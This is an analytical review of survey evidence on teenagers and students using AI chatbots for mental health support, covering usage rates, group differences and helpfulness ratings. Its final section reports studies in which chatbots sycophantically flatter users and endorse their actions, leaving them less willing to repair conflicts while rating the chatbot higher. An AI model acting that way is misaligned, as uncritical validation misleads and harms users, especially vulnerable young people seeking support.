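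Bodner and colleagues also seem to have made a mistake in citing the Internet Matters survey. They list 16% of the children in it as wanting a friend, but Internet Matters gives that figure only for vulnerable children, meaning those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. The figure for all chatbot users was 6%.

Surveys in the review that verified respondents' identity found an average rate of use of 19%, compared with 35.8% for those that didn't or gave no details. Bodner and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30–50% of the responses in some online surveys. Fake respondents could push up the rates found by online panels, but the difference between these two groups of surveys is weak evidence that they did.

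The 19% is the average of five surveys, with results of 5%, 12%, 15%, 16% and 47%. The 47% comes from a survey of only 107 members of the public, and without it the average drops to 12%. The 35.8% group is just as mixed, and it includes surveys whose methods the team could not establish. One of these appears to be the American survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, which used panels randomly sampled from US households. The two groups also differ in country, age and wording, and any of these differences could produce a gap of this size even if no bots answered the surveys.

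## Is use growing, and how fast?

Use is probably growing, but the best evidence comes from the US. The share of 12- to 21-year-olds there who had ever asked AI for advice when upset rose from 13.1% to 19.2% during 2025. Most of the growth was among occasional users, as the share who asked at least once a month stayed at about 8%.

Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that use in England has risen since spring 2025, relying mainly on these American figures. The figures come from two surveys led by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. McBain and colleagues published the first in 2025, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reported the second.

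### The two RAND surveys

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | February to March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Panels | RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | RAND's American Life Panel |
| Responses | 1,058 of 2,125 people contacted (49.8%) | 1,009 of 1,727 people invited (58.4%) |
| What the question covered | Advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | Advice about mental health from an AI chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
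| Examples given | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI, Meta AI |
| Had ever done this | 13.1% | 19.2% |

Both panels recruit from random samples of US households, but the results still depend on who replies, and about half the people contacted for the first survey did not reply.

The surveys were eight or nine months apart, a shorter gap than most accounts suggest. The first paper dates its fieldwork to February and March 2025, but in the second paper, McBain and colleagues date that survey to 2024 and describe the rise as a one-year change. RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), also describes a rise of "more than 40%" over a year; the exact figure is 47%. Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* gives 60%, which is what you get by rounding the two results to one in eight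 and one in five before comparing them.

Both questions asked whether the person had *ever* used a chatbot for advice. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a break-up once in 2023 counts in both surveys, so the total can keep rising even if the number of people using chatbots for advice each month stays the same. A better measure of growth is how quickly new people are trying it. ChatGPT had been available for about 27 months when the first survey took place, so the total had grown by an average of half a percentage point a month. Between the surveys it grew by about 0.7 points a month, which is faster but much less dramatic than a jump of 47%.

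### How much of the rise is real?

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If both surveys were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from 2.9 to 9.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is greater because the researchers weighted the answers. In the first survey, 147 people aged 18 to 21 represented 37% of the population. Doubling the variance of both results as a cautious allowance for the weighting gives an interval of 1.6 to 10.6 points, which still excludes zero.

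A small part of the rise comes from the second sample being older. Children aged 12 to 14, who are the least likely to use chatbots for advice, made up 30% of the weighted sample in the first survey and 20% in the second. They cover three of the ten years of age in the surveys, so 30% is closer to the expected share. With the first survey's age mix, the second result would be about 18%.

The new wording is a bigger problem. "Stressed" covers a lot of ordinary teenage life, including exams, and a student who had never gone to a chatbot when sad or angry might well have asked one for help with revision before a test. McBain and colleagues call the change in wording slight, and when discussing the survey's limitations they quote the question without "stressed", although their methods section and the press release both include it. The second survey also named Character.AI and Meta AI, and asked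 about "AI chatbots", which a 12-year-old is more likely to recognise than "generative AI".

After adjustment for age, the increase is about five percentage points. These changes could explain all of it only if roughly one in four of the users in the second survey would have answered no to the first survey's question. This is possible, given how much wording affects the results of other surveys.

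The results by age are some evidence against the idea that the word "stressed" caused the rise. If it had, the figure should also have risen among 18- to 21-year-olds, but it barely changed, from 22.2% to 24.1%. The overall results therefore imply that the rate among 12- to 17-year-olds roughly doubled, from about 8% to 16%, or to a little over 14% if the balance of younger and older teenagers is held constant. A better explanation may be that younger teenagers were catching up with a habit already common among young adults. But the first figure for young adults is based on those 147 people, and the true rate could easily have been 16% or 29%, so their apparent lack of growth is weak evidence.

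### Monthly use did not rise

McBain and colleagues also asked users how often they sought this kind of advice. In the first survey, 65.5% sought it at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. Multiplying each figure by the proportion of young people who were users gives the rate among all young people.

| Share of all 12- to 21-year-olds | February to March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
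| Had ever asked AI for this kind of advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Asked at least monthly | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Asked less often | 4.5% | 11.0% |

All of the growth was among occasional users, whose share more than doubled. In the second paper, the researchers report that one in 12 respondents sought advice at least monthly, but they do not compare this with the first survey.

The frequency options match well enough for the comparison. Both surveys offered "hardly ever", monthly, weekly, and daily or almost daily. The first also offered "never", which three of its 112 users chose despite having just reported using AI for advice. Without that option, those three would presumably have chosen "hardly ever", so the monthly figure would be the same.

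Weekly use looks flat as well. In the first survey, 38 people (3.6% of respondents, unweighted) used AI for advice at least weekly. In the second survey, 3.2% did, after weighting.

Because these numbers are small, monthly use could have risen by three percentage points or fallen by nearly four, with the same allowance for weighting as before. These surveys could have missed a rise from 8.6% to 11%, which would matter a great deal to school counsellors.

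The pattern has two plausible explanations. Many young people may have tried asking a chatbot for advice during 2025 without making a habit of it, at least not yet. Or the broader question in the second survey may have picked up occasional users whom the first survey missed, in which case part of the growth in occasional use would not be real. The broader question would not hide growth in regular use, because any effect it had on the count of monthly users should have been to raise it, and the second survey found no more of them. The surveys therefore offer no sign that heavy reliance on chatbots was spreading quickly in 2025.

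Students could tick OxWell's AI box after only one use in the past year. If English teenagers followed the same pattern, the next OxWell figure could be well above 2.7% even if no more of them confided in a chatbot every week.

### Newer figures for students and teenagers

Only RAND has surveyed young people twice with nearly the same question about emotional support. Several newer surveys report striking figures, but each covers only one point in time.

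The most widely reported British figure is for university students. The University of Bath announced in *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) that a quarter of 2,020 Bath students had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) gives the exact figure as 25.1%. Waterman (2026) reports in *One in four students use AI for mental health support* that 8.6% of respondents saw the AI as a personal therapist or coach.

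Only 9.1% of invited students took part. Those who had used AI for their mental health may have been more willing to answer questions about it, and even a modest difference in willingness would matter with so few responses. If students who didn't respond used AI for support at half the rate of those who did, the rate across the whole university would be about 14%.

The difference between OxWell's 2.7% and Bath's 25.1% is not evidence that use is growing. The Bath students were older, all attended one university and chose to answer a survey, and there is no earlier Bath figure for comparison. The University of Bath team is now planning a study across several universities.

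Cibyl, a company that researches students and graduates, found even higher use in 2026. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 33% of Cibyl's respondents used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, and 18% named a chatbot as one of the places they had turned to when struggling. The 18% figure is probably closer to what most people mean by support, since the AI users most often used the tools to find clarity or work out the steps to deal with a difficult situation.

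Cibyl runs its survey every year, but its results are hard to compare over time. The number of respondents fell from over 12,000 in 2024 to 4,637 in 2026. In the last year, the share of graduates rose from 6% to 20%, and the share of people over 25 from about a quarter to nearly half. A change in AI use between those samples could be due to the different mix of respondents.

The Pew Research Center found that 12% of American teenagers use AI for emotional support or advice, according to the news report *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. Common Sense Media's figure from spring 2025 was also 12%. The two organisations used different samples and questions, so the matching figures do not show that use stayed the same.

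### British schoolchildren in 2026

The newest figures for school-age children in the UK come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), which the communications regulator Ofcom published on 24 November. It found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

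An Ofcom report from earlier in 2026 found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The drop from 11% to the later 9% is not evidence of a decline, because the 11% appears to cover all children and the 9% only those who use chatbots, and the wording differs.

On general use, the earlier report found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI. The later figure of 81% leaves out children under 11, so the two do not show a 25-point rise within a few months. A fairer comparison is with a previous edition of Ofcom's research. According to Turner, that edition found that half of 8- to 17-year-olds who went online used AI tools. General use has therefore grown, and more children could now turn to a chatbot for support, but these figures do not show how many did. Most children use chatbots for other things, and over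 half of the young users in the November research used them for homework or hobbies.

A second round of OxWell or the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, with the same AI question, would be much better evidence. Neither team appears to have published one by early December 2026. Until one does, any current figure for England is a guess based on other surveys.

As a rough guess, use among OxWell's students would have reached 4.0% by November 2025 if it had grown by 47%, like the overall RAND figure, or about 5.5% if it had doubled, as it seems to have done among American under-18s. Both estimates may be too high. Part of the American rise may come from the new wording, and the American figures count everyone who has ever tried it, including people who have since stopped, whereas OxWell's question covers only the past year.

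Ofcom's November figure provides a rough check a year later. If about eight in ten children use chatbots, and 9% of those use them for company or someone to talk to, then roughly 7% of all children do so. Company is not the same as mental health support, but this suggests that repeating OxWell's question would be more likely to produce a single-digit figure than one close to 25%.

Hao Yu, one of the researchers behind the RAND surveys, told the Harvard Gazette that the team will run follow-up surveys and will most likely find higher numbers. The monthly figure will be a better measure of growth than the share who have ever tried it, which will probably rise whatever happens to regular use.

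## Which students were more likely to use AI for support?

The odds of using AI for mental health support were about three times as high for Asian students and students from "other" ethnic groups as for White students. The odds were also higher for trans and gender-diverse students, and for students who were often lonely or hungry, had self-harmed, or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Most of these results are unsurprising, because distressed teenagers seek more help of almost every kind. The ethnic difference is harder to explain, because in an earlier OxWell wave Asian students were less likely than White students to have had support from anyone.

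### How the comparison works

Raw percentages are a poor guide to why groups differ. Lonely students, for instance, are more likely to be depressed, so a high rate of chatbot use among them might reflect depression more than loneliness. To account for such overlaps, Okechukwu and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how a yes-or-no outcome varies with each of several characteristics while holding the others equal.

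The method works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is a student's chance of having used AI for support, and each x is a number that represents a characteristic, such as 1 for an Asian student and 0 for a White student. The software finds the values of b that best fit the students' answers. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a characteristic's b gives its adjusted odds ratio.

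Suppose 2% of White students used AI. Their odds of using it are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 3.27 gives odds of 0.0667, which is a chance of 0.0667/1.0667, or about 6.3%. "Three times the odds" means nearly the same as "three times as likely" when a behaviour is this rare, but not when it is common. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 50% to only 77%.

Odds ratios in this model multiply, so the odds of using AI for support are about 3.5 times as high (2.24 × 1.58) for a trans student who is often lonely as for a similar student who is neither.

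The model includes ten student characteristics. Four concern identity: gender, ethnicity, key stage (school stages for ages 11 to 14, 14 to 16 and 16 to 18) and whether students considered themselves neurodivergent, for example because of autism or ADHD. Two concern mental health: students' scores on the RCADS-25, a 25-question scale of anxiety and depression symptoms, and whether they had ever self-harmed. The other four are bullying, loneliness, going to bed hungry because of a lack of food at home, and a combined measure of parents' mental health and substance use.

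The results cover the 22,659 students (94% of the sample) who gave complete answers on all ten. "Prefer not to say" must usually have counted as an answer, because Fazel and Patel report that 10% of students chose it for the self-harm question alone, and only 6% of the sample was left out.

### The results

| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 3.27 | 2.64–4.04 |
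| "Other" ethnic group | 3.27 | 2.44–4.33 |
| Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 | 1.61–3.09 |
| Often went to bed hungry | 1.87 | 1.18–2.85 |
| Often lonely | 1.58 | 1.20–2.10 |
| Bullied two or three times a month | 1.57 | 1.05–2.28 |
| Depression and anxiety symptoms, per standard deviation | 1.46 | 1.32–1.62 |
| Bullied once, twice or a few times recently | 1.42 | 1.14–1.76 |
| Had ever self-harmed | 1.39 | 1.09–1.78 |

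Black students and those of mixed ethnicity also had higher odds than White students, but by less than the two groups in the table.

The odds ratio for symptoms, 1.46, covers a difference of only one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A student one standard deviation above the average has 2.1 times the odds of using AI for support (1.46²) compared with a student one standard deviation below it. That is about as large as the difference for trans and gender-diverse students.

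The overall rate was 2.7%, but it varied widely between ethnic groups. If the raw differences between groups are similar to the adjusted ones, between 1.6% and 1.9% of White students used AI for support, compared with 5% to 6% of Asian students. Students from minority ethnic groups would then make up more than half of the users, although they were 32% of the sample.

Some of these results are much firmer than others. The model includes at least 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no groups really differed. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. After this correction, the results for the two ethnic groups, trans and gender-diverse students, and symptoms would easily remain significant. Those for frequent loneliness and occasional bullying would only just remain significant, and those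 for self-harm, frequent hunger and bullying two or three times a month would not.

The model also does not account for the clustering of students within schools, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. The result for Asian students is strong enough to hold despite this, since even an interval 2.4 times as wide on the model's logarithmic scale would run from 2.0 to 5.4.

Joke answers are a bigger concern for the small groups. A student who ticks the AI box for fun may also claim to belong to an unusual group or to go to bed hungry every night. About 1,330 students were in the "other" ethnic group, and 50 joke answers among them could produce their whole difference from White students. It would take about 130 in the Asian group, which had nearly 3,400 students. Among the 480 or so students who often went to bed hungry, about ten joke answers could produce the group's whole difference.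 The "other" ethnic group was also more than twice as large in OxWell as in the school census, which could be a sign of joke answers but may just reflect the areas surveyed.

Students who had been bullied occasionally were more likely to use AI than those with no recent bullying, but students bullied every week did not differ significantly from that group. Small numbers may be part of the reason, as only about 5% of students reported weekly bullying. The model also includes loneliness and depression, which may account for some of the link between severe bullying and AI use. These results therefore don't show that occasional bullying drives teenagers to chatbots while constant bullying doesn't.

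### Girls, older students and neurodivergent students

The paper reports no significant difference in chatbot use between girls and boys or between key stages. Neurodivergent students and students whose parents had problems also did not differ significantly from their peers. The results for sex and key stage are surprising because McBain and colleagues found clear differences by both sex and age in the American survey of November 2025.

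| RAND survey, ages 12 to 21 | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Female, compared with male | 2.10 | 1.36–3.23 |
| Aged 15–17, compared with 12–14 | 2.84 | 1.53–5.28 |
| Aged 18–21, compared with 12–14 | 3.65 | 1.98–6.74 |
| "Other" race or ethnicity, compared with White | 2.50 | 1.22–5.13 |
| Had spoken to a physician about mental health in the past six months | 1.89 | 1.18–3.03 |

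RAND's model included sex, age, race, region, metropolitan residence and contact with a physician, but no measure of symptoms. McBain and colleagues suggest that girls may use chatbots more because they have more mental health conditions. After the OxWell model adjusted for symptoms, self-harm and loneliness, the difference between girls and boys was no longer significant, as expected if that explanation is right. This is only a partial test because the surveys also differed in country and wording.

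Something similar may have happened with age. Fazel and Patel found that the share of students who had ever self-harmed rose from 9% in Year 7 to 24% in Year 13, so a model that holds self-harm and symptoms equal removes some of the difference between younger and older students. RAND's question about "ever" using a chatbot may also have widened the age gap, because an 18-year-old has had more time to try one than a 12-year-old.

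A group can therefore have an adjusted odds ratio close to 1 and still have used AI at a different rate from other students. Of the students who identified as autistic, 30% scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety, compared with 12% of all students. They may well have used chatbots more than their classmates, with the difference explained in the model by their symptoms. Adjusted odds ratios are more useful to researchers studying why groups differ, but a school deciding which students to talk to about AI needs the raw rates.

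This may also be why the OxWell result doesn't quite match an earlier British survey by Internet Matters, which found that children with special educational needs or health conditions were especially likely to treat chatbots as companions. That survey didn't account for differences in loneliness between the groups, and companionship also differs from mental health support.

### Why might ethnicity matter?

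The paper does not explain the ethnic differences. Possible reasons include barriers to other help, stigma, privacy, and heavier use of AI in general. The evidence for each is incomplete, and the statistical model includes none of them.

#### Barriers to other help

The best English evidence on ethnic differences in support comes from OxWell's 2023 wave, analysed by White and colleagues. In the past year, 29.5% of White students had received mental health support from any source, compared with 22.2% of Asian students, 21.3% of the "other" group and 20.8% of Black students. Asian students had about two thirds of the odds of White students of getting any support in 2023, but over three times the odds of using AI for support in 2025.

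This fits the idea that chatbots appeal to students who find other help hard to get. The other groups fit it less well. Black students were the least likely to have had support, but their odds ratio for using AI was smaller than that of Asian students. Students of mixed ethnicity were the most likely to have had support, at 31.7%, yet they used AI more than White students did.

The 2023 figures also don't show whether students who went without help couldn't get it, didn't need it or didn't want it. White and colleagues did not test the reasons, and the percentages do not account for differences in distress. They noticed that support from parents, siblings and friends seemed especially important in the Asian, Black and "other" groups. Some of these students may prefer to avoid professionals even if they could see one.

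#### Stigma

A teenager who would be ashamed to tell a relative or counsellor about depression can tell a chatbot without anyone knowing. In American interviews for Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), some young people repeatedly described chatbots as a place where nobody would judge them or use their secrets against them. A Black teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body for this reason.

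Stigma could explain the English results only if it were stronger among Asian students than White students, or had more effect on Asian students' choices. Neither OxWell paper measured stigma. The interviews explain why a chatbot might appeal to a teenager of any background, but they can't show that it appeals to one ethnic group more than another.

#### Privacy

Students may also worry about who will find out that they sought help. In an optional part of the 2025 survey, 57% did not know whether their parents would be told if they got mental health support. Fazel and Patel believe this uncertainty puts some students off seeking help. A chatbot won't contact a student's parents, but the conversation isn't necessarily confidential.

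If Asian students were less sure about confidentiality, or faced worse consequences if their parents found out, privacy could explain some of the difference. But the 57% figure covers all ethnic groups together, and it comes from the minority of students who continued to the optional questions, among whom girls were overrepresented.

#### Heavier use of AI in general

Teenagers who already use ChatGPT every evening for homework may be more likely to ask it about a panic attack. If Asian students in England use AI more overall, they might also use it more for mental health support.

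The best comparison by ethnic group is Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, based on a survey of 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025. It found that Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots more than White teenagers did, but only Black teenagers were more likely to use them for emotional support or advice (21%, compared with about one in ten Hispanic and White teenagers). The sample had too few Asian teenagers to report their results separately.

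Access to chatbots also can't fully explain why Asian students were more likely than White students to use them for mental health support. In spring 2025, 64% of the British children surveyed by Internet Matters had used a chatbot. If 64% of OxWell's White students and every Asian student had used one, Asian students would have been only 1.6 times as likely as White students to have done so. The ratio for mental health support was about twice that. Asian students could still have used chatbots more often or trusted them more.

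#### Schools

A fifth possibility is that the difference comes from the schools students attend. Schools vary in their ethnic mix, and also in their rules on AI, lessons about it and provision of counsellors. If ChatGPT happened to be more popular at the schools with the most Asian students, Asian students would use it more on average even if they used it no more than their White classmates. The researchers could check this fairly easily by comparing Asian and White students within the same school.

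The American figures suggest that the pattern among minority teenagers is not the same everywhere. In Pew's survey, Black teenagers were about twice as likely as White teenagers to use chatbots for emotional support. McBain and colleagues found no such difference in whether Black respondents had ever asked for advice (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.40 to 1.55). Among those who had asked, Black respondents had over five times the odds of doing so every month, but that result is based on only 16 Black users and its interval runs from 1.4 to 20.7. RAND's result for "other" ethnicities, a group that includes Asian Americans, resembles OxWell's, but it is based on only 17 users.

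### Are chatbot users more vulnerable?

Okechukwu and colleagues advise clinicians, schools and policymakers that students who use AI for support are "likely a more vulnerable group". This is probably right on average, and several other surveys support it. Times Higher Education reports that students with the lowest wellbeing at the University of Bath were more likely to use AI for support. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health, which found that the heaviest users included young people who had faced bullying or violence at home. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes American research that also found a link between how children use chatbots and their mental health.

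Students who used chatbots for support could be more vulnerable on average than other students even if most of them were not vulnerable. About 13% of OxWell students were often lonely. Even if they had used chatbots at three times the rate of everyone else, they would have made up only 31% of users. Students who often went to bed hungry were 2% of the sample, and at that same higher rate they would have made up 6% of users.

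The results also don't show that vulnerable students favour AI over other help, because these students were more likely to get other kinds of help too. In 2023, 12.6% of students with raised depression and anxiety scores had received formal support, compared with 6.8% of all students, and 21.0% had received support from a parent, compared with 13.9%. Gender-diverse students and those who didn't disclose their gender were more likely than either boys or girls to have had support from someone. Testing whether AI has a special appeal for these groups would require comparing chatbot users with students who sought help elsewhere. The OxWell model compares chatbot users with all other students, including the many who sought no help.

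The largest differences in the analysis were between ethnic groups, but these are weak evidence of how troubled the users were. Being Asian is not a sign of poor mental health, although the paper's summary mentions "minoritised and more psychosocially vulnerable groups" together. Fazel and Patel found that students from ethnic minorities felt as safe at school, and on the way there, as other students did.

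OxWell cannot show whether lonely students turn to chatbots or whether using chatbots makes students lonelier. Students also reported bullying over the last couple of months but AI use over the whole year, so a student could have asked ChatGPT for help in July and was first bullied in January.

#### Teenagers affected by violence

The Youth Endowment Fund found the largest differences. Among teenagers, 38% of victims of serious violence and 44% of those who had committed it had used a chatbot for advice or support, compared with 23% of those with neither experience.

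These are raw percentages, and the groups differ in many other ways. Among teenagers who had committed serious violence, 64% had high or very high levels of mental health difficulties, compared with 20% of those with no experience of violence. Among teenagers with a diagnosed or suspected condition, 50% of those who had committed serious violence were waiting for treatment, compared with 22% of those with no experience of violence. The fund acknowledges that its findings don't show whether violence causes mental health problems or the reverse.

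Violence doesn't seem to lead teenagers to AI in particular. The Youth Endowment Fund also found that 92% of teenagers who had committed serious violence had sought some kind of help online or by helpline, compared with 48% of those with no experience of violence. The first group was therefore 1.9 times as likely to use any digital source, the same ratio as for chatbots.

Careless answers may have exaggerated both figures. Someone who ticks boxes without reading the questions could report violence, a diagnosis and chatbot use. Because few teenagers have seriously hurt anyone, a small number of careless respondents could make up a large part of the group who report doing so. The 81% of perpetrators who reported a diagnosed condition may be accurate, but careless answers could also produce a figure that high.

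Even if the 44% is right, most of the fund's chatbot users had no involvement in serious violence. Chatbot use was 25% among all teenagers, only slightly above the 23% among those with no experience of serious violence.

OxWell's results are also of little use for identifying individual users. Suppose a White student with average symptoms, who is not lonely and has never self-harmed, had a 1% chance of having used AI for support. Under the model, the chance would be just under 10% for an Asian student who is often lonely, has self-harmed and has symptoms one standard deviation above average. If a school used this second profile to look for users, about nine in ten of the students it picked out would not have used AI for support.

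## How helpful was the support, and what can the rating show?

Of the chatbot users who rated the support, 55.9% called it helpful, 31.4% said it was neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% called it unhelpful. In RAND's American survey, the helpful share was 91.7%, but most of the difference could come from the answer options in each survey. Neither figure shows whether anyone's mental health improved, and in experiments, people rated a chatbot more highly when it agreed with them.

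Of the 662 users, 580 gave a rating. Depending on how the other 82 would have answered, between 48.9% and 61.3% of all users found chatbots helpful, and between 11.2% and 23.6% found them unhelpful. Okechukwu and colleagues warn against ignoring the one in eight raters who found chatbots unhelpful, and among all users that share could be almost one in four.

Joke answers could have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the 580 students had ticked the AI box as a joke and picked a rating at random, about 61% of the genuine users would have rated the support helpful and 8% unhelpful.

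### Why is the American figure so much higher?

In RAND's November 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues asked users how helpful the advice had been. Of these users, 25.0% answered "very helpful", 66.7% "somewhat helpful" and 8.3% "not helpful". The 91.7% combines the first two answers. RAND's survey from early 2025 found almost the same combined share, 92.7%.

Unlike OxWell, RAND's survey offered no neutral answer. A girl who asked ChatGPT about a row with a friend and got sensible advice she had already thought of could choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful" in OxWell. In RAND's survey she would have to choose between "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and many people in her position would probably choose "somewhat helpful".

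If all the neutral students in OxWell had done that, 87.2% would have counted as finding AI helpful. That is 4.5 percentage points below RAND's figure, a difference that chance could explain. If half of them had chosen "somewhat helpful" and half "not helpful", the OxWell figure would be 71.6%, and more than half of the original gap would need another explanation.

The two surveys' ratings could differ for several reasons. RAND's users were American and as old as 21, they rated "advice" rather than "support", and most answered later in the year than the OxWell students. To find out how much the scale matters, researchers would have to put both questions to the same people, or give each version to a random half of one sample. Until then, comparing the shares who were dissatisfied (12.8% and 8.3%) is safer than comparing the shares who were satisfied.

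### How do chatbots compare with other help?

The 55.9% figure can't be called high or low without a comparison. The closest comparison from England is the 2023 OxWell wave, in which White and colleagues asked students about 18 sources of support. These are some of the results.

| Source of support in 2023 | Share of its users who found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Friends known in person | 91.1% |
| Parents and carers | 87.4% |
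| Other adults at school | 81.8% |
| Private counsellors and therapists | 73.0% |
| GPs | 69.2% |
| School nurses, counsellors and pastoral staff | 67.9% |
| Websites and online forums | 56.3% |
| NHS child and adolescent mental health services (CAMHS) | 55.5% |
| Helplines | 54.5% |

The 55.9% for AI can't be compared directly with the 2023 survey's figure for CAMHS, the NHS's specialist service, to show that teenagers find ChatGPT as helpful as a psychiatrist, because the two surveys used different scales. The 2023 scale had five answers, none of them neutral. Two were negative, the milder being "not helpful enough". White and colleagues counted the other three as helpful, the lowest being "just about helpful enough".

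Nobody knows which of these answers the neutral chatbot users of 2025 would have picked. AI's score would have risen to 87.2%, level with parents, if they had all said "just about helpful enough", but stayed at 55.9%, level with CAMHS, if they had all said "not helpful enough". We therefore can't tell from the 2023 ratings where AI belongs on the list. Ratings of other sources from the 2025 wave, on the same scale as the AI question, would be far more useful, but the chatbot paper doesn't compare them.

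An English national survey that White and colleagues cite found a similar ranking of human sources of support. Of the children with mental health difficulties who had used professional services, 61–73% found them helpful, compared with 85% for friends and family.

Even ratings on the same scale can mislead, because different teenagers use different sources of support. CAMHS treats some of the most unwell teenagers in the country, and White and colleagues point out that someone with moderate or severe depression may not find any support helpful, including treatment they need. Among students with raised depression and anxiety scores, only 49.8% found CAMHS helpful. Ratings also reflect the person giving them. Students who found their parents helpful were more likely to find other sources helpful too, and those who didn't tended to find little else helpful.

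A fairer test would compare the ratings the same students gave to a chatbot and to a counsellor. Many students could take part, since nearly half of OxWell's chatbot users had also received help from health or social care services.

### Did some groups find AI more helpful?

Asian students were the only group significantly more likely to call AI helpful. Their adjusted odds ratio compared with White students was 2.14 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 3.50). If half of White users found AI helpful, about 68% of similar Asian users would too. The result would barely remain significant after correction for the 20 or so comparisons in the model, so it needs to be repeated in another survey. Okechukwu and colleagues don't offer a reason for the difference.

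The lack of other differences is weak evidence that none exist, because the model includes only 541 students. If a group made up a tenth of the users, and 56% of everyone else found AI helpful, the survey would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the group's figure was 74% or higher, or 36% or lower. Even if girls and boys used AI in equal numbers, the survey could easily have missed a ten-point gap between them. These estimates are optimistic, because overlap between the characteristics makes differences harder to detect.

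RAND's surveys show how unreliable results from small groups can be. In the first, Black users' odds of finding the advice helpful were 0.15 times those of White users, but only about eight of the 112 users in the survey had called the advice unhelpful. McBain and colleagues suggested that chatbots might lack cultural competency. In the second survey, all 16 Black users appear to have called the advice helpful, so the researchers could not calculate an odds ratio.

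### What might "helpful" mean?

OxWell did not define "helpful", and students gave one rating for a whole year of conversations. A student might have used ChatGPT to calm down before an exam, to understand a diagnosis or to avoid feeling alone at night.

In a study published in 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI for their mental health. According to Dolan, the users described an "emotional sanctuary" that gave them companionship and guidance. Some felt rejected when a chatbot forgot what they had told it or when its safety guardrails were triggered. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, and 19 volunteers can't show how common these experiences were, but the interviews suggest that a survey rating may not show whether a chatbot responded well. A student may rate a chatbot "unhelpful" after it stops a conversation about self-harm and gives a helpline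 number, even though that may be the right response.

Good ratings can be just as hard to interpret. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a week later anyway. A boy who messages ChatGPT in a panic the night before a mock exam will probably be calmer once the exam is over, and he may give the chatbot some credit. OxWell measured symptoms only once, so it can't show whether students who called AI helpful had improved, or improved more than similar students who never used it.

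Ratings still have some value. White and colleagues cite research linking young people's views of their support to how well treatment works. A teenager who finds support useless is also unlikely to keep using it.

Still, people can become attached to a chatbot without their health improving. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others British politics. The emotional group came to rely on the chatbot more than the politics group did, but rated their conversations as less helpful, by an average of 4.3 points out of 100, and the gap grew during the month. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from the four weeks of use. The participants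 were ordinary adults who had not sought help, so many may have had little room to improve.

The decline also means that a student asked straight after a first conversation may rate the support more generously than one looking back over a year.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily, flatter them and approve of what they have done. It is a problem for surveys because it can make a conversation more pleasant without improving the advice. McBain and colleagues raise this possibility about their own helpfulness figures. MindSite News took its headline from a young user who said of AI, "It just tells me what I want to hear."

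The tendency is widespread. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper's 2025 preprint describes a test using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's readers had voted that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

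The same team then tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves as 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to make amends, and rated the chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality. The agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

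This is the most worrying result for a survey like OxWell. People gave better ratings to a chatbot that had made them less likely to repair a relationship, and most of them would presumably have ticked "helpful" in such a survey.

Sycophancy probably raises a rating more when the user wants emotional support or validation than when they want information or new perspectives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that gave several perspectives. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem (validation and recognition of the user's strengths). For practical information and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant.

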